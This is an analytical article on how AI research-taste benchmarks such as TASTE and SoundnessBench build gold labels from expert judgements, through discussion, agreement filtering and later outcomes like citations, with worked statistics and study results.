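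A model could be good at judging which project would succeed but bad at predicting the preferences of a researcher with unusual taste, or the reverse. Judgement matters more if the model is to stand in for a mentor. The ranking of models on *TASTE* depends on which question the evaluator asks, and the margins of error are too wide to say which ranking is better.

Giving models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments had mixed effects. With both the examples and the instructions, Kimi K3 rose to 66%, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. Baig and colleagues distrust the gains because the models' justifications relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. One model, for example, described a researcher as a cautious scorer who rarely gave a 4. Since one person supplied 41% of the labels, learning that person's habits could raise a model's score without improving its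 judgement. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the main results.

### Was the comparison fair to the models?

Readers raised this question when the authors posted the benchmark online. One objected to the conclusion that models perform worse than human researchers, because the researchers' agreement was near chance before they discussed their judgements, and the models had no such discussion.

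The author who replied accepted the facts. He argued that it is more principled to give a model more reasoning effort than to make copies of it imitate a discussion, because a capable enough model should use its thinking time more efficiently than that. But he conceded it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. He had left this out because each label took only two people, working for less than an hour each. The reader still thought the conclusion should change.

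The reader's argument is stronger, because the ceiling compares an anchor rater who had a discussion with held-out raters who also had one. It therefore measures how well researchers agree after discussing in pairs. The team could measure the effect of discussion by comparing the gold labels with the held-out raters' scores from before their discussions. If those earlier scores matched the labels only 65% of the time, Fable 5 would look much closer to a researcher working alone.

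*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives reason to doubt that discussion would help the models as much as it helps people, although the result may not hold for stronger models such as Fable 5.

The reader who thought ten minutes per proposal was too short for the researchers also objected that the models wrote fairly little and could not search the web. A model that cannot look up earlier work will find it harder to judge whether an idea is new. Baig and colleagues accept that time can matter. In a separate comparison of human-written and model-written proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings, agreement was about 50%, and they concluded that the reviewers would have needed both more time and a discussion.

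There appear to be no published *TASTE* scores for models released since July 2026, and related tests give mixed results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on AI research problems and scored the results. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the margin of error is wide. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, propose and rank their own experiments, and found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it wrote down first. The 60% from August may be out of date, but these results cannot replace it because neither test involves choosing between proposals for whole projects.

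### Older ways of organising experts

Researchers studied how to combine expert opinions long before anyone needed labels for AI models. In the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, experts answer a question separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, usually over several rounds. The experts do not meet, so a senior or talkative member has less chance to dominate.

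The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), described by Hemming and colleagues in 2018, lets experts talk to each other. They make private estimates, discuss the differences, and then make new private estimates, which an organiser combines, usually by averaging. Baig and colleagues say that their procedure resembles IDEA, but it leaves out the aggregation. Each gold label in *TASTE* is one person's revised judgement, so any error peculiar to that person remains in it. Baig and colleagues tested averaging only with scores from before discussion, and averaging the revised scores might work better.

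In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), a large crowd answered general-knowledge questions with known answers, first individually and then through discussion in groups of five. The average of a few groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups talked separately, so a mistake in one did not spread to the others, and averaging their answers cancelled some of the errors.

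*TASTE* has the separate groups, but it takes its labels from Ana's pair and uses Carla's pair only to check them. Pooling both pairs would probably give better labels, but it would leave no independent raters to estimate the ceiling. With six raters per prompt, a builder could pool two pairs and keep the third as a check.

Navajas and colleagues also limit their claim to general knowledge, where a group can easily tell whether an answer is right. If someone in a group remembers the height of a tower, the others have good reason to accept that answer. But a researcher who insists that a project lacks novelty may be just as persuasive and still be wrong.

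### Eight hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues tried a much longer discussion on philosophical questions. Their raters judge arguments against a position, not the position itself. To test reliability, four raters each scored the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed and revised their scores during seven to eight hours of meetings and further exchanges in writing.

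The team told raters to change a score only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. On a scale where zero means identical ratings, raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Some convergence is inevitable with this measure, because the final average is calculated from the final scores.

Differences of more than 0.3 between two raters remained on only three critiques. One came from incompatible readings of the text, another from how persuasive the raters found an intuitive example, and the third from disagreement about how far the original position already allowed for the objection. Raters also came to agree on the strength of a critique while still disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true, which supports the decision to rate arguments rather than conclusions.

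Before the discussion in *TASTE*, the main rater reviewed most of her scores with language models' ratings available to her. Her average distance from the final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the level the group reached after hours of discussion. She felt that rereading had helped far more than the models' ratings. This was one person, and her own scores fed into the final average, but the result suggests that a second look can produce much of the gain in agreement that people credit to discussion.

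*TASTE* did not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of seeing the proposals again. Raters who revised their scores after a discussion had also seen the proposals a second time. A comparison group that reread the proposals alone for twelve minutes would show how much the conversation contributed, and would be easier to arrange than pairing researchers up.

### Learning or conforming

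Discussion can lead people to agree because one of them learns something or because one of them gives way. The narrow differences that Cooper and colleagues report after eight hours could have either cause. Their instruction to ignore mere disagreement should have reduced conformity, but people do not always know why they changed their minds.

*TASTE* uses two separate pairs of researchers, so simple deference within pairs can't explain a real rise in agreement across them. Suppose every researcher working alone is right 62% of the time, and in each pair one partner, picked at random, adopts the other's answers. Partners then always agree. But Ana's answer is still one person's judgement, so she matches Carla, who is in the other pair, 53% of the time, the same as if both had worked alone.

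Discussion can raise agreement by giving people better information. If Ben tells Ana about a paper that makes a proposal redundant, and Dev tells Carla about the same paper, both women lower their scores for a good reason. But separate pairs can also converge on a shared bias. The objection "This isn't novel" is easy to raise and hard to answer in twelve minutes. If one person in each pair raises it and the other concedes, agreement between the pairs rises even if the project would have been worth doing.

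*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a finding that the effect of deliberation varies with the strength of the group's initial bias, and that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth. This favours pairs over big panels, but using pairs would help little if most researchers in a field share the bias.

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations, so they could check what was said before each score changed. A rater who changed a score after the partner pointed out a misread sentence or an unfamiliar paper probably learned something, while one who changed it after hearing only that the partner disagreed probably conformed. Benchmark builders could also include a few proposals with a known flaw, such as an experiment that cannot answer the question it is meant to answer. If raters who missed the flaw recognise it after talking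 to a partner who noticed it, that is direct evidence that discussion improves judgement, at least for errors of that kind.

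## What changes when only agreed items are kept

Keeping only the items raters agree on changes which items the benchmark contains, so a score on the filtered benchmark means something different from a score on the full one. Filtering does not change the raters' judgements, as discussion can.

Some builders collect several judgements of each item and keep the items on which the raters agreed. Others keep items that show some sign that raters would agree, such as one rater's strong confidence or a large gap between two scores. Baig and colleagues used signs of this kind for *TASTE*. Raters sometimes agree by luck, and a filter on observed agreement can't separate luck from a clear difference in quality. A filter on confidence avoids this problem but only works if raters can tell when others would agree with them.

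### Agreement by luck

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of clear and contested items. On a clear item, 90% of all raters would choose the same answer, but on a contested item only 55% would. The builders ask three raters about each item and keep only the items on which all three agree.

All three people choose the more popular answer to a clear item 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and the less popular one 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so 73% of clear items pass. For contested items, the figures are 0.55³ = 16.6% and 0.45³ = 9.1%, so 26% pass. Clear items now make up 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.26) = 74% of the benchmark, up from 50%. The rest are contested items on which three people happened to agree, even though people in general are almost evenly split on them.

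A fourth rater would agree with the label on 90% of the clear items and 51% of the contested ones, or about 80% overall. The first three raters agreed on every remaining item only because the builders had dropped the rest. Statisticians call this drop in agreement regression to the mean. Things that pass a test partly by luck tend to do less well when tested again, just as students with the top marks in one exam usually get slightly lower marks in the next.

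The builders therefore need held-out raters to measure how good the filtered labels are. If they reported the agreement among the first three raters as the human ceiling, that ceiling would be 100%, and a model that judged exactly like a typical rater would seem to fall 20 points short.

| Raters who must all agree | Items kept | Clear items among those kept | Another rater agrees with the label |
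|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100% | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 66% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 49% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 86% |

Requiring more raters to agree helps, but each extra rater adds cost and leaves fewer items. Agreement with a new rater cannot exceed 90%, because one rater in ten disagrees even on clear items.

Luck also affects which answer becomes the gold label. On 35% of the contested items that pass with three raters, all three chose the answer that most raters would reject. These items make up about 9% of the filtered benchmark, and a model that always predicted the majority view would be marked wrong on them.

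In computational linguistics, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009) separated easy items, on which annotators agree, from hard ones, on which their answers are close to guesses. They pointed out that hard items remain in the agreed part of a dataset when annotators happen to guess the same answer. High overall agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for extracting a reliable set of items.

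In the simplest version of their model, two raters always agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones, so they agree on half of the hard items. The agreed items therefore include, on average, one hard item for every disagreement. With 80% agreement, the raters disagree on 20 items in 100, all of them hard, and another 20 hard items are probably among the 80 that the builders would keep.

The *TASTE* raters agreed on only 53% of preferences before discussion. If every pair is either obvious or a coin toss, 47 of every 53 agreements were accidents. Even if the builders had required all four raters to agree, accidental agreements would have outnumbered clear pairs by about two to one. The assumption that pairs divide this way is extreme, but agreement alone would clearly have been a weak basis for filtering.

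A single rater's confidence can stand in for agreement and requires fewer labels. Suppose one rater judges equal numbers of clear and contested items, and feels confident about 80% of the clear ones and 30% of the contested ones. If the builders keep only the confident judgements, clear items make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% of the benchmark. This is about the same share as with three unanimous raters, with a third of the labels. But the labels are worse, and another rater would match 73% of them instead of 80%, because one person picks the less popular answer more often than three people do together.

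With this method, every other rater can also serve as a check, since none of them influenced which items were kept. But the builders still need to run that check, because some raters are confident about everything.

### From 35,209 papers to 1,099 proposals

*SoundnessBench* is a much larger benchmark whose builders filtered mainly on observed agreement. It tests whether a model can tell from a machine-learning research plan, without the results, whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The builders started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2022 to 2026 and ended with 1,099 proposals, about 3% of them, in three main steps:

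1. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident (at least 3 out of 5 on average) and gave similar scores for soundness.
2. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2. They dropped everything in between.
3. A language model extracted the research plan without the results. The builders kept the plan if the paper's text supported at least 70% of the claims in it.

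The second step also removes some papers on which reviewers nearly agree. A paper with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, for example, is dropped because its average is 2.75. The remaining unsound and sound proposals have widely separated average scores, 1.77 and 3.22.

The published examples show how different the two groups can be. One unsound proposal (score 1.0) was to replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute value function and test it only on MNIST, a basic dataset of handwritten digits. One sound proposal (score 3.25) was to develop a theory of when researchers can recover the parameters of certain statistical models, then check it on increasingly large simulated datasets.

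The 12 models tested still did badly. Under standard instructions, they approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones.

The stricter instructions mostly made models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. Models were scored by averaging the share of sound proposals they approved and the share of unsound ones they rejected, so guessing would score 50%. They scored 59% under the standard instructions and 58% under the strict ones. GPT-5.4 did best under the standard instructions, at 70%, but rejected every proposal under the strict ones. So the items experts agree on are not necessarily easy for models.

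### A second opinion on the agreed labels

The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, including results that the models could not see. To check whether this difference explained the models' errors, *SoundnessBench* had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. In effect, these researchers were held-out raters for labels that had already passed a strict filter.

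The published results imply that the new expert agreed with the reviewers' label on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. The fourth rater in the earlier example had the same agreement rate, but this is a coincidence, since the experts also had less information than the reviewers. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had judged sound, but approved only 17 of the 208 that the reviewers had judged unsound. The reviewers had probably accepted some plans that looked doubtful on paper because they had seen good results.

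The same results make it possible to estimate how often the average model approved each kind of proposal under the standard instructions.

| Who considered the proposal sound | Proposals | Approved by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and the new expert | 69 | 92% |
| Only the new expert | 17 | about 87% |
| Only the reviewers | 50 | about 71% |
| Neither | 191 | 63% |

Models were more likely to approve proposals that people also approved, and they agreed more closely with the expert, who had seen only the plan, than with the reviewers, who had seen the results. But they still approved 63% of the proposals that both the reviewers and the expert considered unsound.

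Keeping only the 260 agreed proposals barely changed the main finding. Models approved 65% of the unsound proposals under the reviewers' labels and 63% once the disputed proposals were removed. The 74% for the full benchmark is not comparable because it includes proposals that no expert relabelled. Wrong labels could explain most of the approvals of unsound proposals only if the reviewers and the expert often made the same mistake.

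The filter made more difference to the sound proposals. Models approved 84% of the proposals that the reviewers considered sound, and 92% of those that the expert also considered sound. The average of the success rates on sound and unsound proposals rose from 59% to 64%, so removing disputed labels made the models look somewhat better at telling the two apart. This improvement is uncertain because there were only 69 agreed sound proposals.

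The rejection rate also changed little when the builders kept only sound proposals from papers that ICLR had chosen for a talk or a highlighted slot. Models with the strict instructions rejected 61% of these, compared with 64% of all the sound proposals.

None of these comparisons shows how models would handle borderline proposals, because the builders removed proposals with middle scores before the experts saw any. A disputed proposal in *SoundnessBench* is one on which a single expert disagreed with a group of confident reviewers. A funder would also have to judge proposals with an average score of 2.5, which could be much harder.

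### The labels that other researchers rejected

Baig and colleagues filtered *TASTE* without using the held-out researchers' scores, so they could still check which of the 92 gold labels those researchers supported.

| Held-out researchers' comparisons | Pairs | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most supported the label | 63 | 64% | 57% |
| Most went against it | 16 | 56% | 56% |
| Evenly split | 6 | 50% | 83% |
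| Only ties | 7 | 43% | 57% |

These samples are too small to show whether Fable 5 really does better on the supported pairs. Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take nearly 600 pairs of each kind. Kimi K3's 83% on evenly split pairs is based on five pairs out of six.

The split is more useful for showing how the scores would have changed if Baig and colleagues had kept only the 63 supported pairs. Fable 5's score would have risen from 60% to 64%, while Kimi K3's would have fallen from 59% to 57%. The human ceiling would have risen from 77% to at least 87%, assuming each pair counts equally, because the researchers who set the ceiling would also have chosen the pairs. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers would have grown from 17 points to at least 23 without any change in how anyone judged the proposals.

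Dropping the 16 rejected pairs might also have removed some good labels. If only the anchor rater knew of a paper that made one proposal pointless, the anchor rater was right and the majority was wrong. These cases look the same as ordinary mistakes in the scores, but the recorded discussions might show the difference.

### What the remaining items test

Keeping only agreed items removes those where raters have to trade one criterion against another. Suppose researchers agree about the importance and tractability of every proposal and differ only in how they weigh the two. They all prefer a proposal that scores 4 on both to one that scores 3 and 2. In the earlier example, collecting real prompt-injection attacks was more important and inventing new ones was more tractable, so collecting was the better choice only if importance had more than 60% of the weight. If researchers' weights on importance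 are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, two thirds prefer inventing attacks, and two researchers picked at random agree only 56% of the time.

A strict filter would keep the first pair and probably drop the second. If only pairs like the first remain, a model that ignores importance will score as well as one that weighs both criteria sensibly, so the benchmark can no longer detect when a model weighs them differently from every researcher in the field.

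Filtering narrows what the benchmark measures from how well a model judges proposals in general, including the trade-offs, to how well it recognises clear differences by standards that the raters share. A model that fails to recognise clear differences probably can't be trusted to judge proposals in general. But a model that succeeds may still be little help to a mentor who has two good proposals and can fund only one.

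Sometimes an evaluator wants to test shared standards. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark that grades models' answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Its HealthBench Consensus subset uses only 34 important criteria that physicians validated by consensus. If physicians agree that an answer should send someone to an emergency department, a model that fails to do so has made a serious mistake, and the contested criteria aren't needed to show that. The subset is a much weaker test of how well a model handles questions on which good doctors differ.

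HealthBench also has a subset called HealthBench Hard, on which the best model scored only 32% at the time of release. Selecting items that models score poorly on is different from selecting items on which experts agree, but a benchmark builder can do both. Items that meet both criteria are the most useful for finding models' weaknesses, because a wrong answer on one is hard to attribute to a bad label.

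Even a difference that is clear to experts can be subtle for a model. *SoundnessBench* took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it could detect a gross mismatch. But it also noticed that an unsound proposal for speech-processing models claimed greater efficiency and listed no way to measure it, then gave this weakness too little weight and approved the proposal.

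A model can also do fairly well on agreed items for poor reasons. In the same benchmark, a rule that approved proposals above a certain length got 63% of the sound ones and 59% of the unsound ones right. Its average of 61% was slightly above the average model's 59%. The comparison favors the rule, because the builders used the labels to set the length threshold. Still, length carries some information about these labels, perhaps because careful authors describe their experiments in more detail. Builders should test such simple rules on their benchmark before and after filtering, since filtering may have made the rules more accurate.

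### Does filtering penalise original work?

The most serious objection to keeping only agreed items is that experts may be divided over original ideas. A benchmark without those ideas would mainly test whether a model recognises good conventional work.

Original proposals could lose out in two ways. If they divide raters, the pairs containing them drop out, and the benchmark neither rewards nor penalises a model for ranking them higher. If raters agree that they are worse, the pairs stay and the gold labels favour the conventional proposals. The second problem is worse, and filtering on agreement will not remove it.

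The first effect may be fairly mild. Suppose 30% of pairs contain an original proposal, and 20% of these pairs are clear, compared with 60% of the others. If raters judge clear and contested items as in the earlier example and three raters must agree, pairs with an original proposal fall from 30% of the benchmark to 22%. Many remain because raters agree on some of the clear pairs and, by chance, on some of the contested ones.

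#### Scientists who like disagreement

Many scientists seem to regard disagreement among reviewers as a mildly good sign. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers to rank projects for funding. All of them had won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which decides mainly by average review score. For each project, the researchers saw a real title and abstract and thirty invented review scores, with their average and spread.

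The average score mattered most in whether a project was chosen. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average raised a project's chance by 18 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores raised it by 1.8 points. Carson and colleagues give the example of two projects that both average 6.3 out of 9. The NIH would rank both near the middle. Ranked by the researchers' preferences, the one with more disagreement would be at the 63rd percentile and the one with less at the 44th.

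Researchers who worked close to a project's topic valued disagreement among reviewers more, and those furthest from the topic hardly valued such disagreement at all. This somewhat supports the idea that disagreement carries information specialists can use. But in a second experiment, when a smaller budget forced researchers to drop one of their chosen projects, they tended to drop one that had divided the reviewers.

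The result supports the objection less than it first appears to. Carson and colleagues assigned the scores themselves, so the projects with more disagreement were not actually more original. They measured what researchers believe about disagreement and had no data on whether disputed projects turn out better. They also found no preference for projects whose scores formed two separate clusters, the pattern one would expect if reviewers belonged to two camps with different priorities. That estimate was imprecise, so a modest preference remains possible.

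The builder of a pairwise benchmark has to record an answer for each comparison, and reviewers who disagree about a project don't supply one. A funder can back the same project as a gamble without deciding which reviewers are right.

#### Marking down the newest ideas

A medical school's grant competition provides evidence that reviewers mark down very original work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned each of 142 researchers to review 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers did not know who had written them. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals but fell with novelty among the most novel ones.

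If reviewers in other fields behave the same way, they could agree closely that a highly original proposal is the worse one, and its low score would become a high-agreement gold label. Boudreau and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias that leads reviewers to misjudge ideas from outside the established way of working. They acknowledge that highly novel projects may instead have lower expected value, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down. They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but they could not vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same.

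#### Novelty in TASTE

The *TASTE* labels seem to favour novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer, which was more important and which was more tractable, then correlated the models' answers with the gold labels.

| What the models rated | Correlation with the researchers' labels | Correlation with the same models' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.12 |
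| Importance | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Tractability | −0.42 to −0.29 | −0.44 to −0.28 |

The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and harder to carry out. The models' preferences depended heavily on importance and hardly at all on novelty. On this evidence, a model could improve its score on *TASTE* by giving more weight to novelty, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

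However, the finding doesn't rule out a penalty for the most original work. Baig and colleagues' selection method probably favored less novel proposals, so most may have been in the range where Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rise with novelty. The two results are compatible if researchers like somewhat new ideas but distrust very new ones.

The instruction to mark down proposals that added nothing new probably also contributed. The correlations come from only 92 pairs, 40 of which include one of the same four proposals, so a few researchers' preferences among a few proposals could account for much of the pattern. The novelty ratings also come from models, so they may not reflect whether an idea is new.

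A better test would compare the pairs that passed the filters with those that did not. Before filtering, builders could have people outside the rating panel score every proposal for novelty. If the most novel proposals were much rarer in the final benchmark than in the original set, the filter would be removing them. If they were equally common but kept losing, the raters would be marking them down. The builders would still need other evidence to decide whether the raters were wrong. Baig and colleagues have the scores for all 135 proposals, so the first half of this test would take little extra work.

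### Training a model on agreed labels

Keeping only agreed items matters more if developers use the resulting labels for training. Baig and colleagues suggest using *TASTE* to evaluate training methods, and a small benchmark may be enough for that. A developer training a model directly would need many more labels and could use similar filters to produce them.

A model trained on the agreed labels would learn the standards that raters share, which is useful if it currently approves most unsound proposals. It would also learn anything else that predicts the labels. On labels like those in *SoundnessBench*, it could gain a little accuracy by favouring long proposals. If the developer then rewarded another model for writing proposals that the first model approved, the proposals would probably get longer whether or not the experiments got better.

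Labels like those in *TASTE* could push a model towards proposals that seem new but are hard to carry out. The raters had some reason to overlook practical difficulties, because their instructions said that somebody would adjust each project's scope later. A mentor can do that if the model only suggests ideas, but a model that runs its own experiments would have to do it itself.

Training can also push proposals beyond the range that the raters saw. If every rated proposal was only moderately novel and raters usually preferred the more novel one, the ratings contain no evidence that the reward should stop rising with novelty. A model trained on them could learn to favor ideas so far from existing work that the same raters would have rejected them.

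A model trained only on agreed pairs would get almost no guidance on trade-offs. Its choice between an important project and a tractable one would depend on how it had learned to weigh those qualities elsewhere, and a benchmark of agreed items would not reveal that weighting.

The model would probably become overconfident too. In the example with three unanimous raters, 90% of all raters prefer the popular answer to a clear item, but that answer is the gold label for 99.9% of the clear items that pass. On contested items, 55% of raters prefer the popular answer, but it is the gold label for 65% of those that pass. A model trained to predict the filtered labels would therefore overestimate how much experts agree. Developers could detect this by setting aside some contested items before training and comparing the model's stated probabilities on them with the share of held-out raters who chose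 each answer.

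## Alternatives to agreement: later outcomes and the full spread of judgements

Discussion and filtering both produce one answer per item, and that answer is still somebody's opinion. Evaluators can instead wait to see how the research turns out and use the result as the correct answer, or they can keep every rater's judgement and score models against all of them.

### Carrying the ideas out

The most direct way to learn how a research idea turns out is to test it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas from their 2024 study, 24 from a language model and 19 from people. Reviewers in that earlier study had rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of specialists. Each researcher chose some preferred topics, received a random idea from one of those topics, and wrote a short paper on the results. Each idea took 103 hours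 on average. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1 to 10) | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

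Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. People's ideas ended up with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance.

The scores before execution also barely predicted the scores afterwards. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the people's. Noise in the reviews explains some of this. If each set of scores had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if every idea turned out as good as it had looked. The samples are also small. Still, the first set of scores would have been poor gold labels for predicting the second.

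Reviewers of an untested idea often assumed that it would work. One expected a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Nearly all the reviewers who saw results took them into account, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

The "outcome" for each idea is still the opinion of four or five reviewers, although they had more evidence than the first reviewers. They may also have applied a stricter standard, because the overall score of people's ideas fell by 0.6 while the scores for those ideas' novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed. A stricter standard would affect both groups of ideas, so the comparison between them still holds.

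How an idea is carried out also affects its results. One of the model's ideas was to have native speakers of several languages rate a system's answers, a plan that excited the first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an automated judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, although excluding them did not change the main result. A single attempt can't show whether the idea or its execution was bad. Having two teams attempt each idea would help, but each attempt cost about $2,700 in pay alone. The 135 *TASTE* proposals are four-month projects for two people, and even at that price, carrying them all out once would cost about $360,000.

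Execution quality is easier to hold constant when a machine does the work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn have the same coding agent run the experiments that each model designs, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. They score compute efficiency, so by their definition a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the compute has twice the taste. But *TasteVal* fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't measure the mentor's decision about which problem to fund.

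### Results that somebody has already paid for

Published papers contain thousands of results that evaluators can reuse. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from the same conference paper, such as two jailbreaking methods. The gold label is the idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and each pair has at least three benchmarks. Student annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. They found errors in 11% of the labels in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth, so even measured results need careful labelling.

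Wen and colleagues then gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, with five researchers judging each pair. On average, the researchers agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (49%).

The 75% overstates how much the researchers agreed, because each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority. As in the radiology example, five people tossing coins would score 69%. The 75% implies that any two of these researchers agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs. If they were better than chance and their errors were independent, that much agreement would mean each was right about 70% of the time, and a majority of five on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. The margin of error on 45 pairs is about 15 points, so bad luck can hardly explain a score of 49%.

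Each of these pairs had a correct answer, so the researchers must have lacked sufficient competence, independence or both. Wen and colleagues report that mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled the researchers. A shared attraction to complicated methods would explain why they agreed without being accurate. The test is small, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, so experts may do better on ordinary ones. Still, it is one of the few direct tests of whether expert consensus about research ideas is right, and the consensus was no more accurate than chance.

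A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a tool for searching earlier papers, got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the researchers. That lead could be luck, but the same system scored 77% on the full test set. It was also scored more strictly than the researchers, since an answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the two ideas was swapped.

The benchmark covers much less than the mentor's question. An idea counts as better if it wins on the chosen measures, even if the problem is unimportant or the improvement trivial. Human judgement also shapes the data before a model is given any pair of ideas. Researchers chose the benchmarks and ran the competing methods themselves, usually hoping their own would win, and peer reviewers decided which papers a conference would publish. Most ideas that failed early never reached a paper. *Teaching Language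 Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar dataset built from public leaderboards, but people still have to decide what a leaderboard measures.

Unpublished projects avoid the filter of peer review. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons from the projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned, asking it whether each new idea had beaten its baseline (the existing method used for comparison). The system was right on 21, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

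### Citations

Citations can serve as the later outcome for work without a benchmark score. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, and labelled the one with significantly more citations as better. They then trained models to pick the better paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model chose correctly 83% of the time, up from 70% before training. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, reached 82%. The best model did equally well on papers published in 2025, after the period its training data covered.

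Citations take time to accumulate, so a label based on them can change. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, but they have to use the counts so far. They acknowledge that some papers attract little notice at first and become influential later. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, which shortens the wait by relying even more on early attention.

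The effect of fashion on citation counts is harder to remove. A weak paper on a popular method may gather more citations than a strong one on a neglected problem. In one published example, the trained model's reasoning included the topic and "citation momentum" along with practical importance, which is sensible for predicting attention but not always for judging merit. Tong and colleagues checked how much such cues matter by comparing papers on similar topics, and papers linked to the same researcher. Training still produced gains of 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model had learned more than which topics and authors are popular.

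Citations also depend on the judgement of other researchers, who are more likely to have read a paper if a prestigious conference accepted it. After training on citations, the best model picked the paper with the higher ICLR review score in 88.5% of pairs, up from about 77%. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that the model's judgement generalises. It also suggests that researchers cite papers for many of the same qualities that reviewers reward, which makes citations a less independent check on reviewers than they first appear.

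Combining several measures does not settle what counts as good research either. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers with a seven-part index. Its weights are machine-learned and are the same for physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. Learning the weights means raters don't have to agree on how much each quality matters, but the benchmark's builders have to decide what the weights should predict.

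None of these labels covers ideas that nobody has tried. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their trained judge to reward another model for proposing new ideas. Three language models compared the proposals with ones the same model made before it was rewarded this way, and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. But when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was 73%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the only evidence that they are better is the three models' opinions.

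### Where a paper was published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use the standing of the journal that published a paper as ground truth. They reduced recent articles to short pitches containing the research question and theory, and asked which of four journal tiers each came from. In management research, they also put 120 pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

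The experts barely agreed on the exact tier, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes near misses less, was 0.307. The experts shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Individual experts named the right tier 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right on 42% of the 89 pitches where one tier clearly won. The best model trained on earlier publications was right on 59% of all 120 pitches.

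The experts' seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who was right. Builders who filter on confidence may therefore not be selecting the more accurate judgements, although these experts, unlike the *TASTE* raters, had not discussed the pitches first. The trained models' confidence was a far better guide to accuracy. Across eight social sciences, their most confident 10% of predictions were 95% correct on average.

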